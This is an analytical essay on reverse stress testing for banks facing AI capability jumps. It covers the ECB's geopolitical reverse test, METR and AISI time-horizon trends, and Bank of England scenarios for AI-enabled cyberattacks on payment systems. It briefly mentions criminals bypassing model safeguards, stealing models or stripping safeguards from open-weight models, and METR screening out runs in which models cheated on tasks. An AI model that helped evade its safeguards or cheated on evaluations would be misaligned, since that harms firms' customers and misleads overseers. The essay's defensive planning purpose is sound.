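Even careful statisticians can suffer from disaster myopia. Suppose a disaster has a 4 percent chance of happening in any year. The chance that a given decade contains none is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent, so a planner who relied on ten years of data would probably find no example. That planner would also underestimate ordinary variation, as an analyst does when estimating a covariance matrix from calm years, and so leave out scenarios that should be kept.

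After years without losses, banks also borrow more and hold less in reserve, so the same shock does more damage. Anyone who then argues for a harsher scenario has to explain why it is needed when the last ten tests were milder and turned out to be harsh enough.

The record for AI contains no disaster, but it is short. If a serious AI-driven outage had a constant 5 percent chance of happening each year, there would be about a 70 percent chance of seeing none in seven years. Because capabilities have grown very quickly in those seven years, the risk was probably lower in most of them than it is now, which makes the absence of a disaster even weaker evidence that the current risk is low.

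There is still a good case for calibrating to history. A supervisor who sets capital requirements has to defend the numbers to banks that will challenge them, sometimes in court, and a precedent from 2008 is hard to dismiss. Historical rules also stop supervisors from softening a test when the industry complains. Most importantly, a scenario can be useful even if it gets the cause of the next crisis wrong. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a bank that is ready for a deep recession is also partly ready for shocks that nobody has thought of.

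The pandemic tested that last argument. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, well above the 10 percent peak in that year's severely adverse scenario, and the scenario had not included the cause. No large US bank failed, but governments gave households and firms enormous support, so nobody can say how the banks would have done on their own capital. The argument is also weaker for operational damage, because a bank with plenty of capital still can't make payments if its systems are down or its records are corrupt.

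History is a reasonable guide to how much loss a bank should be able to absorb, but a much worse guide to which events could cause that loss. In a reverse stress test, people use history to set the size of the loss, then imagine events that could cause it.

### The ECB's reverse test

In November 2025 the ECB called the likelihood of extreme, low-probability events "unprecedentedly high" (Insurance Journal, *Europe's Banks Face 'Unprecedentedly High' Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns*, 2025). It said it was running a reverse stress test because these risks are unpredictable. The test focused on geopolitical risk and covered 110 banks. Each bank had to find a scenario that would lower its core capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with the bank's risk-weighted assets, by 300 basis points, for example from 15 percent to 12 percent.

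The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* explains the choice of 300 basis points. Over the past 15 to 20 years, which include the financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, the median loss in years when an EU banking sector lost capital was around 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB set a somewhat higher figure as the minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose to go above it. The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support, though they could assume that central banks would change interest rates.

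Banks could combine up to five trigger events. The most common included military conflicts, disruption to supply chains and energy, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. The specific conflicts banks named most often were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the US, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. Most of the damage came through the ordinary economy, as borrowers failed to repay loans or banks earned less interest.

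Eighty-six banks named cyberattacks among the operational disruptions their scenario could bring, and 57 ranked them first. But the ECB had left operational risks out of the 300 basis points, so a bank could describe a serious cyberattack without working out its cost. Several banks did include attacks on outside infrastructure, such as power or transport, by estimating how many of their borrowers would default as a result.

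### How the ECB judged plausibility

The ECB (2026) asked for "plausible" scenarios but did not set a probability that they had to meet. It compared each bank's assumptions about GDP, inflation, unemployment and property prices with their historical distributions, and found that some banks needed much bigger shocks than others to lose the same share of capital.

The ECB had two possible explanations for a shock "beyond what is statistically plausible". Either the bank's business was unusually safe, so that only an extraordinary event could hurt it, or its models responded too weakly to bad news. A supervisor has to examine the models to find out which. This is a clever use of plausibility, because an incredible scenario leads supervisors to investigate the bank instead of discarding the scenario. But it checks only the economic consequences, since comparing a fall in GDP with past recessions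 doesn't show whether the war that supposedly caused it is likely.

The ECB mostly criticized how banks translated events into losses. Some banks had calibrated their scenarios crudely or had not connected them to the loans most exposed to the events. In some models, loan losses fell as the economy got worse. Several banks assumed a large loss of capital with hardly any strain on their cash. The median ratio of liquid assets to expected outflows over 30 days dropped only from 186 to 163 percent, still far above the 100 percent minimum. Yet past crises suggest that depositors and lenders withdraw funding when a bank's capital is in doubt.

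Another problem was that a scenario can be credible for a single bank but not when every bank plans the same response. Forty percent of banks intended to sell assets and 22 percent to raise new capital. Any one of them might succeed, but if 40 percent of the euro area's large banks try to sell loans in the same crisis, prices fall and buyers become scarce. Haldane had found the same problem in the tests before 2008.

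Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, complained that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. In late February, less than three months after the ECB announced the test, the Strait of Hormuz closed. Tariffs had shaken markets in April 2025, so these banks seem to have prepared for the most recent shock, as disaster myopia predicts.

About a quarter of the banks did name a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the strait. The published results don't separate banks that had thought of it beforehand from those that added it once it was in the news, so fewer than a quarter may have anticipated it. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one, so a regional lender with no exposure to energy prices could reasonably have left the strait out. But leaving it out was a failure for a bank that depended on energy-intensive borrowers and wrote about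 tariffs instead, and the 300-point target didn't prevent that.

### What reversal solves and what it leaves

In an ordinary stress test of its own design, a bank can cheat most easily by picking a mild scenario and announcing that it would survive. A reverse test prevents this by setting the level of damage in advance, which a mild scenario wouldn't reach. Reverse tests also avoid the question of whether a serious loss could happen at all, where discussions often stall.

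A bank may also be tempted to do the opposite and choose a cause so remote that its board feels free to ignore the result. To limit this, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, propose that banks search for the most probable scenario that breaches the capital threshold. Mokinski's method also searches for the most probable scenario, but for a given severity level rather than a given loss of capital. Suppose a bank loses 50 basis points for each standard deviation by which GDP growth falls, and the same for share prices. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the most plausible way to lose 300 basis points is for each to fall by three standard deviations, at a Mahalanobis distance of 3.46. If GDP growth falls by four standard deviations and share prices by two, the loss is the same but the distance is 4.

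Hurlin and colleagues also keep alternatives that are nearly as probable, even if they describe completely different events. This is sensible because small errors in the estimated distribution can change which scenario is most probable. But the threshold needs correcting before anyone reuses the method, because they set it at 97 percent of the starting capital ratio. For a bank that starts at 15 percent, the threshold is 14.55 percent, a fall of 45 basis points rather than 300.

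The search still needs a probability distribution. For geopolitical risk, researchers can at least try to estimate one from indices of newspaper coverage that go back decades. Even so, *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, an academic's article in Central Banking, objects that only a market could establish what insurance against such losses should cost, and that no such market exists. Without a price or a usable distribution, someone has to read each path and decide whether it is plausible.

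### A reverse test for an AI jump

A planner could start from five working days in which customers of three large banks can't make or receive payments. The choice of five days needs a justification, as the ECB's 300 points did. The justification might be that firms which pay wages weekly would miss a payday, or that the banks' own plans are based on recovery within two days. The planner doesn't need to mention AI at this stage.

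Supervisors then work out what would have to go wrong. Most outages last hours, so a five-day one means that the backups also failed, or that staff could no longer trust the records in either the main or backup system. If three banks fail together, the fault probably lies in something they share, such as a software supplier. Criminals might use an AI model to attack that supplier. Or AI might uncover so many flaws in the supplier's software that the supplier rushes out a repair that breaks its customers' systems. The second path has a partial precedent, without AI, from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

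Working backwards also shows how large a jump the damage requires. Suppose the banks need ten days to test and install an urgent fix, and attackers have so far needed 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, so the banks have 20 days to spare. If a new model makes attackers three times as fast, that margin is gone, and if it makes them ten times as fast, the banks are exposed for a week. The planner can then ask whether a threefold gain is plausible, which is much easier to debate than whether an "AI catastrophe" is plausible.

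Just as the ECB bans assuming government support, planners should not assume that a developer will switch the dangerous model off, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They should also not assume that all three banks can hire the same emergency specialists in the same week.

Reviewers must then estimate the probability of each link in the chain. Suppose they put the chance of a threefold gain within a year at 50 percent, and the chance that criminals get it before the banks speed up their repairs at 40 percent. If both happen, the reviewers see a 10 percent chance of a successful attack on the shared supplier, and a 25 percent chance that such an attack stops payments for five days. The probability of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.5 percent a year. All four numbers are guesses, but a reviewer who thinks the backups are better than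 the last number implies can change it to 5 percent, which lowers the total to 0.1 percent.

A detailed path can make an outage seem more or less likely than it is. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to be true, so vividness is a reason to distrust a scenario. But the 0.5 percent covers only one route to the outage. If the rushed repair adds 0.4 percent and a fault in the banks' own AI systems adds 0.3, the outage has a probability of about 1.2 percent. A planner who applied a 1 percent cut-off to each route separately would exclude all three. It is better to apply the cut-off to the total probability of the damage, and to spend first on whatever helps on every route, such as a separate copy of the accounts from which a bank could restart payments within a day or two.

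## Estimating how large a jump could be

The reverse test relied on a guess that attackers had a 50 percent chance of becoming three times as fast within a year. No public series tracks attackers' speed, but METR and the UK's AI Security Institute track a related measure, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A planner can use their figures to estimate how capable models will be by the end of a planning period and how much further a jump would take them.

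### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current form. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each one. A model then makes six attempts at every task. After reviewers have checked for runs in which it cheated, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

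P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. The horizon at 80 percent success is always shorter. With β at 1, for example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to four hours.

A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. That rate is an average, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

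### Why the doubling time fell

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. The four-month figure dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

These figures cover different periods, which accounts for about half of the difference. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but 165 days for models released since 2023. Dropping the earliest models thus shortens the estimate by 31 days, and the new tasks shorten it by another 34. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. Starting the line in 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days. A planner who quotes METR's doubling time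 therefore has to give the start date as well.

METR updated the series again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the latest measurement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

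### The cyber series

AISI runs a similar series for cyber attacks but uses an 80 percent success rate. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared.

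Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new trend. The faster trend was fairly stable, since leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0. But AISI can't measure precisely how far above the trend the two models are, because its set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

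Other estimates are close. AISI calculated from METR's software results that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. The firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. The agreement makes the upward trend more credible, but all three groups use similar methods and could share the same mistakes.

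### A faster trend or a single jump

When a model lands above the trend line, a planner needs to know whether the line has become steeper or has shifted up once. Suppose capability has been doubling every four months, or three times a year. If the doubling time drops to three months, capability doubles four times in the next year. A single jump worth one doubling, followed by growth at the old pace, also produces four doublings that year. The two forecasts are identical at twelve months, but after three years the steeper line is two doublings higher, a fourfold difference.

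A planner can't tell the two explanations apart from one new model, because it fits both. The number of models needed depends on how noisy the measurements are. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. Suppose a developer releases a leading model every two months, each reading has an independent error of that size, and the old slope is known. If the doubling time had dropped from four months to two, the planner would need four models after the break for the change in slope to be twice its standard error. If it had dropped only to three months, the planner would need eight models, which would take 14 months to collect. Most exercises have to be run sooner than that, so it makes sense to plan for both explanations.

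Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, using at least four or five points, and checked how well it predicted later models. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, progress had sped up. A separate line for reasoning models described the data best. It began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Late 2024 therefore seems to have brought both a jump and faster progress. However, several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

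The fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. A planner should be more cautious about assuming the same speed-up in work that is hard to check.

The same problem arose with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the model scored about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so Mythos Preview arrived roughly four months early, which is about one doubling at a four-month doubling time. But the estimated change in pace depended on where the new trend line began. Progress was an estimated 1.9 times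 as fast as before if the line began at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began one model later, at Opus 4.6.

Later models have made a pure jump, with no change of pace afterwards, less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support such a jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) refitted the same chart and found that a jump fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. Epoch AI found a similar pattern for reasoning models.

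### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides information about the unreleased models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

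The main evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

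*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. If this is right, a planner shouldn't expect the pace to fall back by itself, as it might after a one-off increase in computing power. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

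### What the history of technology adds

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct, for sudden leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) measures a leap by how many years the previous trend would have needed to make the same progress. Ten events produced leaps that were both large, meaning worth at least a hundred years, and robust, meaning they stood out clearly from a well-documented trend. One was the atomic bomb, which brought thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain leaps.

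These counts probably overstate how often technologies jump, because people had suggested many of the trends as likely to contain jumps. They also concern much larger events than most AI planners have in mind. At a four-month doubling time, a jump of one doubling equals four months of progress, while a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom, did not produce even a ten-year jump in AI Impacts' data.

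The study gives planners good reason to treat century-sized leaps as rare, but not small ones. AI's own record is more useful for estimating how often small jumps happen, though it is very short. Since the start of 2023 there have been two reasonable candidates for a jump, reasoning models in late 2024 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is two events in four years, or one every two years. If that rate held steady, the chance of at least one jump in the next year would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. With only two events, the true figure could be far from this, but any sensible plausibility boundary should include a jump of about one doubling.

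### From a trend to a planning margin

To project the horizon forward, a planner can use:

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d + J)

H₀ is the horizon today, T is the number of months ahead, d is the doubling time in months, and J is the number of extra doublings from a jump. The table uses an H₀ of 16 hours, the spring 2026 reading that the Bank of England cited.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | With a jump of one doubling | Growth over 15 months, no jump |
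|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 105 hours | 4.4 times |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 256 hours | 13 times |
| 2 months | 1,024 hours | 2,048 hours | 181 times |

At 40 hours a week, 52 hours is a little over one working week, 128 hours is about three, and 1,024 hours is about half a working year. The choice of doubling time affects the 12-month horizon far more than the jump does. Shortening it from seven months to two multiplies the horizon by about 20, while a jump of one doubling multiplies it by two. Even within METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023, which runs from 107 to 161 days, the 12-month horizon ranges from about 170 hours down to 77.

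The last column is for planners who run exercises on a fixed cycle. If a team writes a scenario three months before its annual exercise and relies on the results until the next one, the scenario has to last 15 months. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by 2^(15/4), or about 13 times, over that period. A scenario based on today's models therefore needs a margin of about 13 times to cover the ordinary trend, and allowing for a jump of one doubling raises that to about 27 times. With the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin is about 18 times before any jump.

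The two-month row is what a four-month doubling time becomes if progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic. The all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 290 hours after a year. METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 would give roughly 240 hours and 8,200 hours, or about four working years. These conversions assume that growth in the time horizon speeds up by as much as the index did. Public models haven't shown a two-month doubling time so far, so it suits a severe scenario better than the baseline.

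The formula involves some double counting, because a doubling time fitted to data since 2023 already includes part of the effect of earlier jumps. Adding J therefore makes the scenario slightly harsher than the record supports. A planner could avoid this by using a larger J with a longer doubling time that reflects only the pace between jumps, but there is too little data to estimate that pace well.

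### What biases the estimate

When models solve nearly every task in a test, the test no longer constrains the upper end of the estimate well. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year's growth at the four-month rate. Adding harder tasks helps, but someone also has to measure how long those tasks take people. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

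The public series also lags behind companies' internal models, and in May METR still had no figure for several models that were already released, including GPT-5.5. If a company's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones, then at a four-month doubling time the real H₀ would be about 1.7 times the published value. A planner can account for this by adding three months to T in the formula.

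Testers can also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write, on each task so that results stay comparable over time. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Criminals with enough money would not have to observe such a limit. The software used to run the tests also affects the results. When METR changed its testing system, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 model on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. AISI also got better results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it first tested, so a jump can occur between versions of a model with the same name.

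The errors described so far mostly make models look weaker than they are, but tidy tasks make them look stronger. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success. Its contractors know little about the background, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. Most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that no program can score. Models did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

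*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between AI performance on tests and in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons Naam extrapolates from capability scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every four months, they would lag the tests by about 20 months. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing.

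This is a strong objection to using the time horizon to forecast how much office work AI will take over. It is weaker for a scenario about software attacks, because an attacker can check immediately whether a break-in has worked, much as an automatic test would. A planner should start from the horizons measured in real work when the scenario is about job losses. The test results are a better guide for a scenario about flaws in payment software, though they still leave out defenders.

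Errors in the current horizon, H₀, also have different effects from errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would change H₀ by as much as a jump of about 1.2 doublings. It would not change the 13-fold margin, which depends only on the doubling time.

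Equal multiples aren't always equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR estimates a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, so models crossed this easier range during the period the four-month figure is based on. That may explain some of the measured speed, which is a reason to give more weight to measurements from longer tasks as they accumulate.

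### Limits that would cap the jump

If developers agreed not to exceed some level of capability, a planner could in principle take that level as the largest jump to prepare for. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal and gives Anthropic's response.

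Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct i-th token a probability pᵢ, its loss over N tokens is L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for tracking progress, and quotes a commentator at METR who prefers limits based on it to limits on computing power because much of the recent acceleration came from using that power more efficiently.

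Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by being rewarded for good results. Developers could also game it fairly easily, and a cap on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

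Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this ratio also held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, and for time horizons, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 7.7 months. Even if every developer kept its promise, a 16-hour horizon would then grow nearly threefold in a year, to about 47 hours, rather than the 128 hours expected without the cap.

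A limit could also make jumps larger. A company that reached it would have reasons to keep preparing its next model, and if several companies met the safety milestone at about the same time, they might release months of accumulated progress together. Publicly visible progress would then come in steps, and J at each step would depend on how long the companies had waited. For now both documents are proposals, and they would not bind a company that never signs up. A planner can model an agreed limit as one scenario but shouldn't yet use it to exclude the others.

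## From a capability jump to financial damage

A planner who allows for a 13-fold longer time horizon knows roughly how capable next year's models might be, but doesn't know whether anyone will lose money. A capability jump causes a financial shock only if someone obtains the model and uses it against unprepared firms, and the damage spreads beyond the first victim. The Bank of England examined these steps in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, three months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview.

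### What Mythos Preview showed

*Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) quotes the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, as saying in April that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open." Days before the launch, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. That assessment may well have been right, but it covered only firms' own use of AI, and the new danger came from outside them.

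By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7 percent, to the maintainers of 281 projects. Candidates are only suspected flaws until someone checks them, so the larger number overstates the danger. But the gap suggests that models now find possible flaws much faster than people can deal with them.

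Commercial software shows the same pattern. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its own products. In May it published 26, covering 75 issues, and AI models scanning its code had found most of them. Together with Mozilla's 423 Firefox fixes in a month, this is good evidence that the number of known flaws has risen sharply.

All these results come from defenders, who had permission to look and faced no opposition. Official statements about what attackers can do seem at first to conflict. In May, the FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave), the Bank and the Treasury said jointly that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. In July, the Bank said that no test had yet shown models carrying out reliable, undetected attacks on well-defended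 targets.

AISI saw the biggest recent gains in finding weaknesses, deciding which ones matter and exploiting them in a laboratory. Staying hidden for weeks inside a bank whose staff are looking for intruders is a different skill. But the Bank thought the missing skills were closely related to ones that had improved quickly, such as using tools and recovering from errors. A planner can therefore assume the current limits in a scenario for next month, but should recheck them before using them in one for next year.

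### How soon attackers get access

Developers restrict some models to trusted users and build safeguards into others, and the best models are expensive to run at scale. The Bank expects these barriers to delay misuse more than prevent it. Criminals can take over a trusted customer's account, bypass a model's safeguards, or steal the model. Running costs also keep falling, so a criminal gang may be able to afford an attack next year that only a government could afford this year.

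Open-weight models are the most predictable route, because their lag behind closed models can be measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities alone, within the four to eight months that the Bank of England cited. On Epoch AI's estimate, counting from April, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026. In its November report, the Bank named open-weight models as one of the two areas in which AI had notably advanced since July.

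If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, then a model that lags the leader by 6.5 months has a horizon about 38 percent as long (2^(−6.5/4.7)). That is a handicap, but an attacker may not need the best model. Open-weight models are cheaper to run, and users can often remove their safeguards with little effort, so these models may become dangerous before they catch up with the leader.

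For a bank, the lag is mainly a warning period. Suppose a bank needs nine months after the release of a powerful closed model to speed up its repairs. An eight-month lag would leave it exposed for one month, a six- or seven-month lag for two or three, and a four-month lag for five. The lag gives no protection if criminals steal the closed model in its first week, so a severe scenario should include early theft even if the central one doesn't.

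Restricting access can also hold back defenders. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) describes Europe's struggle to get access to Mythos. A European bank without the model can't use it to search its own software for flaws, but an attacker with an equivalent model can still target the bank. In *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that Bailey warned the G20 group of large economies that these risks "will not respect national borders".

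### Whether defenders keep up

The Bank's July scenarios depend largely on the backlog of software weaknesses that firms know about but haven't fixed. Fixing one takes longer than outsiders might expect, because staff have to confirm that the flaw is real, judge its severity, find every system that contains it, assign the work, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything. A faster scanner speeds up only the beginning of this process.

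If a firm starts with B₀ unfixed weaknesses, learns of a new ones each month and fixes r, the backlog after t months is:

B(t) = B₀ + (a − r) × t

Suppose a bank has no backlog, learns of 100 weaknesses a month and can fix 120. AI then triples discoveries to 300 a month. The bank raises its capacity by half, to 180, by automating part of the work, but its backlog still grows by 120 a month and reaches 720 after six months. A planner who asks only whether defenders will also use AI would miss this backlog.

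Fixing everything quickly can itself cause outages. If one fix in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that installs 50 fixes a month has a 45 percent chance of at least one such outage in a year (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). A bank that installs 250 a month has a 95 percent chance, and should expect about three such outages a year. This is why the Bank said that operational risk would rise in any scenario, even if no attack succeeds.

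Small firms may suffer more or less than large ones. They often rely on outside suppliers and have simpler systems, so they have less to repair. But they have to wait for the supplier to produce a fix, and they have fewer specialists to install it promptly.

### How one failure becomes many

A cyberattack on one bank harms its customers, but the financial system can usually absorb it. An attack is much harder to contain when banks share a supplier. If five banks each have a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13,000. The chance that they fail in the same week is far smaller. But if all five rely on a supplier that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing that year, they have the same chance of failing together.

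AI could make this worse in two ways. A flaw in a widely used component gives an attacker the same way into many firms, and a model lets the attacker try them all at once. The supplier may also shut down its service as a precaution, which stops the banks' work as effectively as an attack. The Bank's July report also points to telecoms and energy, which every bank depends on but financial supervisors don't control.

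Britain has a legal regime for supervising critical suppliers to the financial sector, but as of April the government had not brought any major AI or cloud company into it. Bruce reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for refusing to commit to doing so by the end of 2026, although a minister expected the first decisions this year. In Europe, Elderson (2026) complained in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* of too much dependence on outside providers, including for payment systems.

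Confidence is the hardest link to estimate. A bank whose systems are down may be solvent, but its customers can't check. If they suspect that their deposit records are wrong, moving their money to another bank is sensible, and the withdrawals can turn a technical failure into a funding crisis. The Bank thinks this is most likely when nobody can judge the size of the incident while it is happening. A planner should therefore specify what the public knows on each day of the scenario, because an outage could do much less damage if the bank can prove by the first evening that its records are intact.

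### The Bank's three scenarios

The Bank described three ways in which capability, access and defence could develop together.

| Scenario | Frontier AI | Defenders | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Gains little further offensive ability and spreads slowly to attackers | Major firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them | Outages from hurried fixes; dependence on a few AI vendors |
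| Alternative | Improves, but can't reliably attack well-defended targets on its own | Large firms adapt; smaller firms and suppliers lag behind | A failure at a shared supplier, or in a sector such as telecoms, hits several firms |
| Worst case | Improves rapidly and reaches attackers quickly | Firms adapt too slowly and the backlog rises sharply | Disruption across payments, trading and settlement |

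The Bank called these scenarios indicative and described them in words, without probabilities or estimates of losses. That is reasonable for a first attempt, since any figures would have been guesses. But a bank can't use them to work out how many days of disruption to prepare for.

The worst case requires rapid AI progress, quick access for attackers, and slow adaptation by firms. A reviewer who multiplies separate estimates for these will tend to put the worst case too far outside the plausibility boundary, because rapid progress makes the other two more likely. It brings open-weight models to a dangerous level sooner and leaves firms less time to adapt. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of rapid progress at 30 percent, of quick access at 50 percent, and of slow adaptation at 40 percent. Multiplying these gives 6 percent. If rapid progress raised each of the other two chances to 70 percent,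 the result would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15 percent.

Even in the best case, the Bank expects constant high-volume patching and outages caused by the patches. A firm that dismisses the worst case therefore still has a reason to plan for more disruption than it did in 2025.

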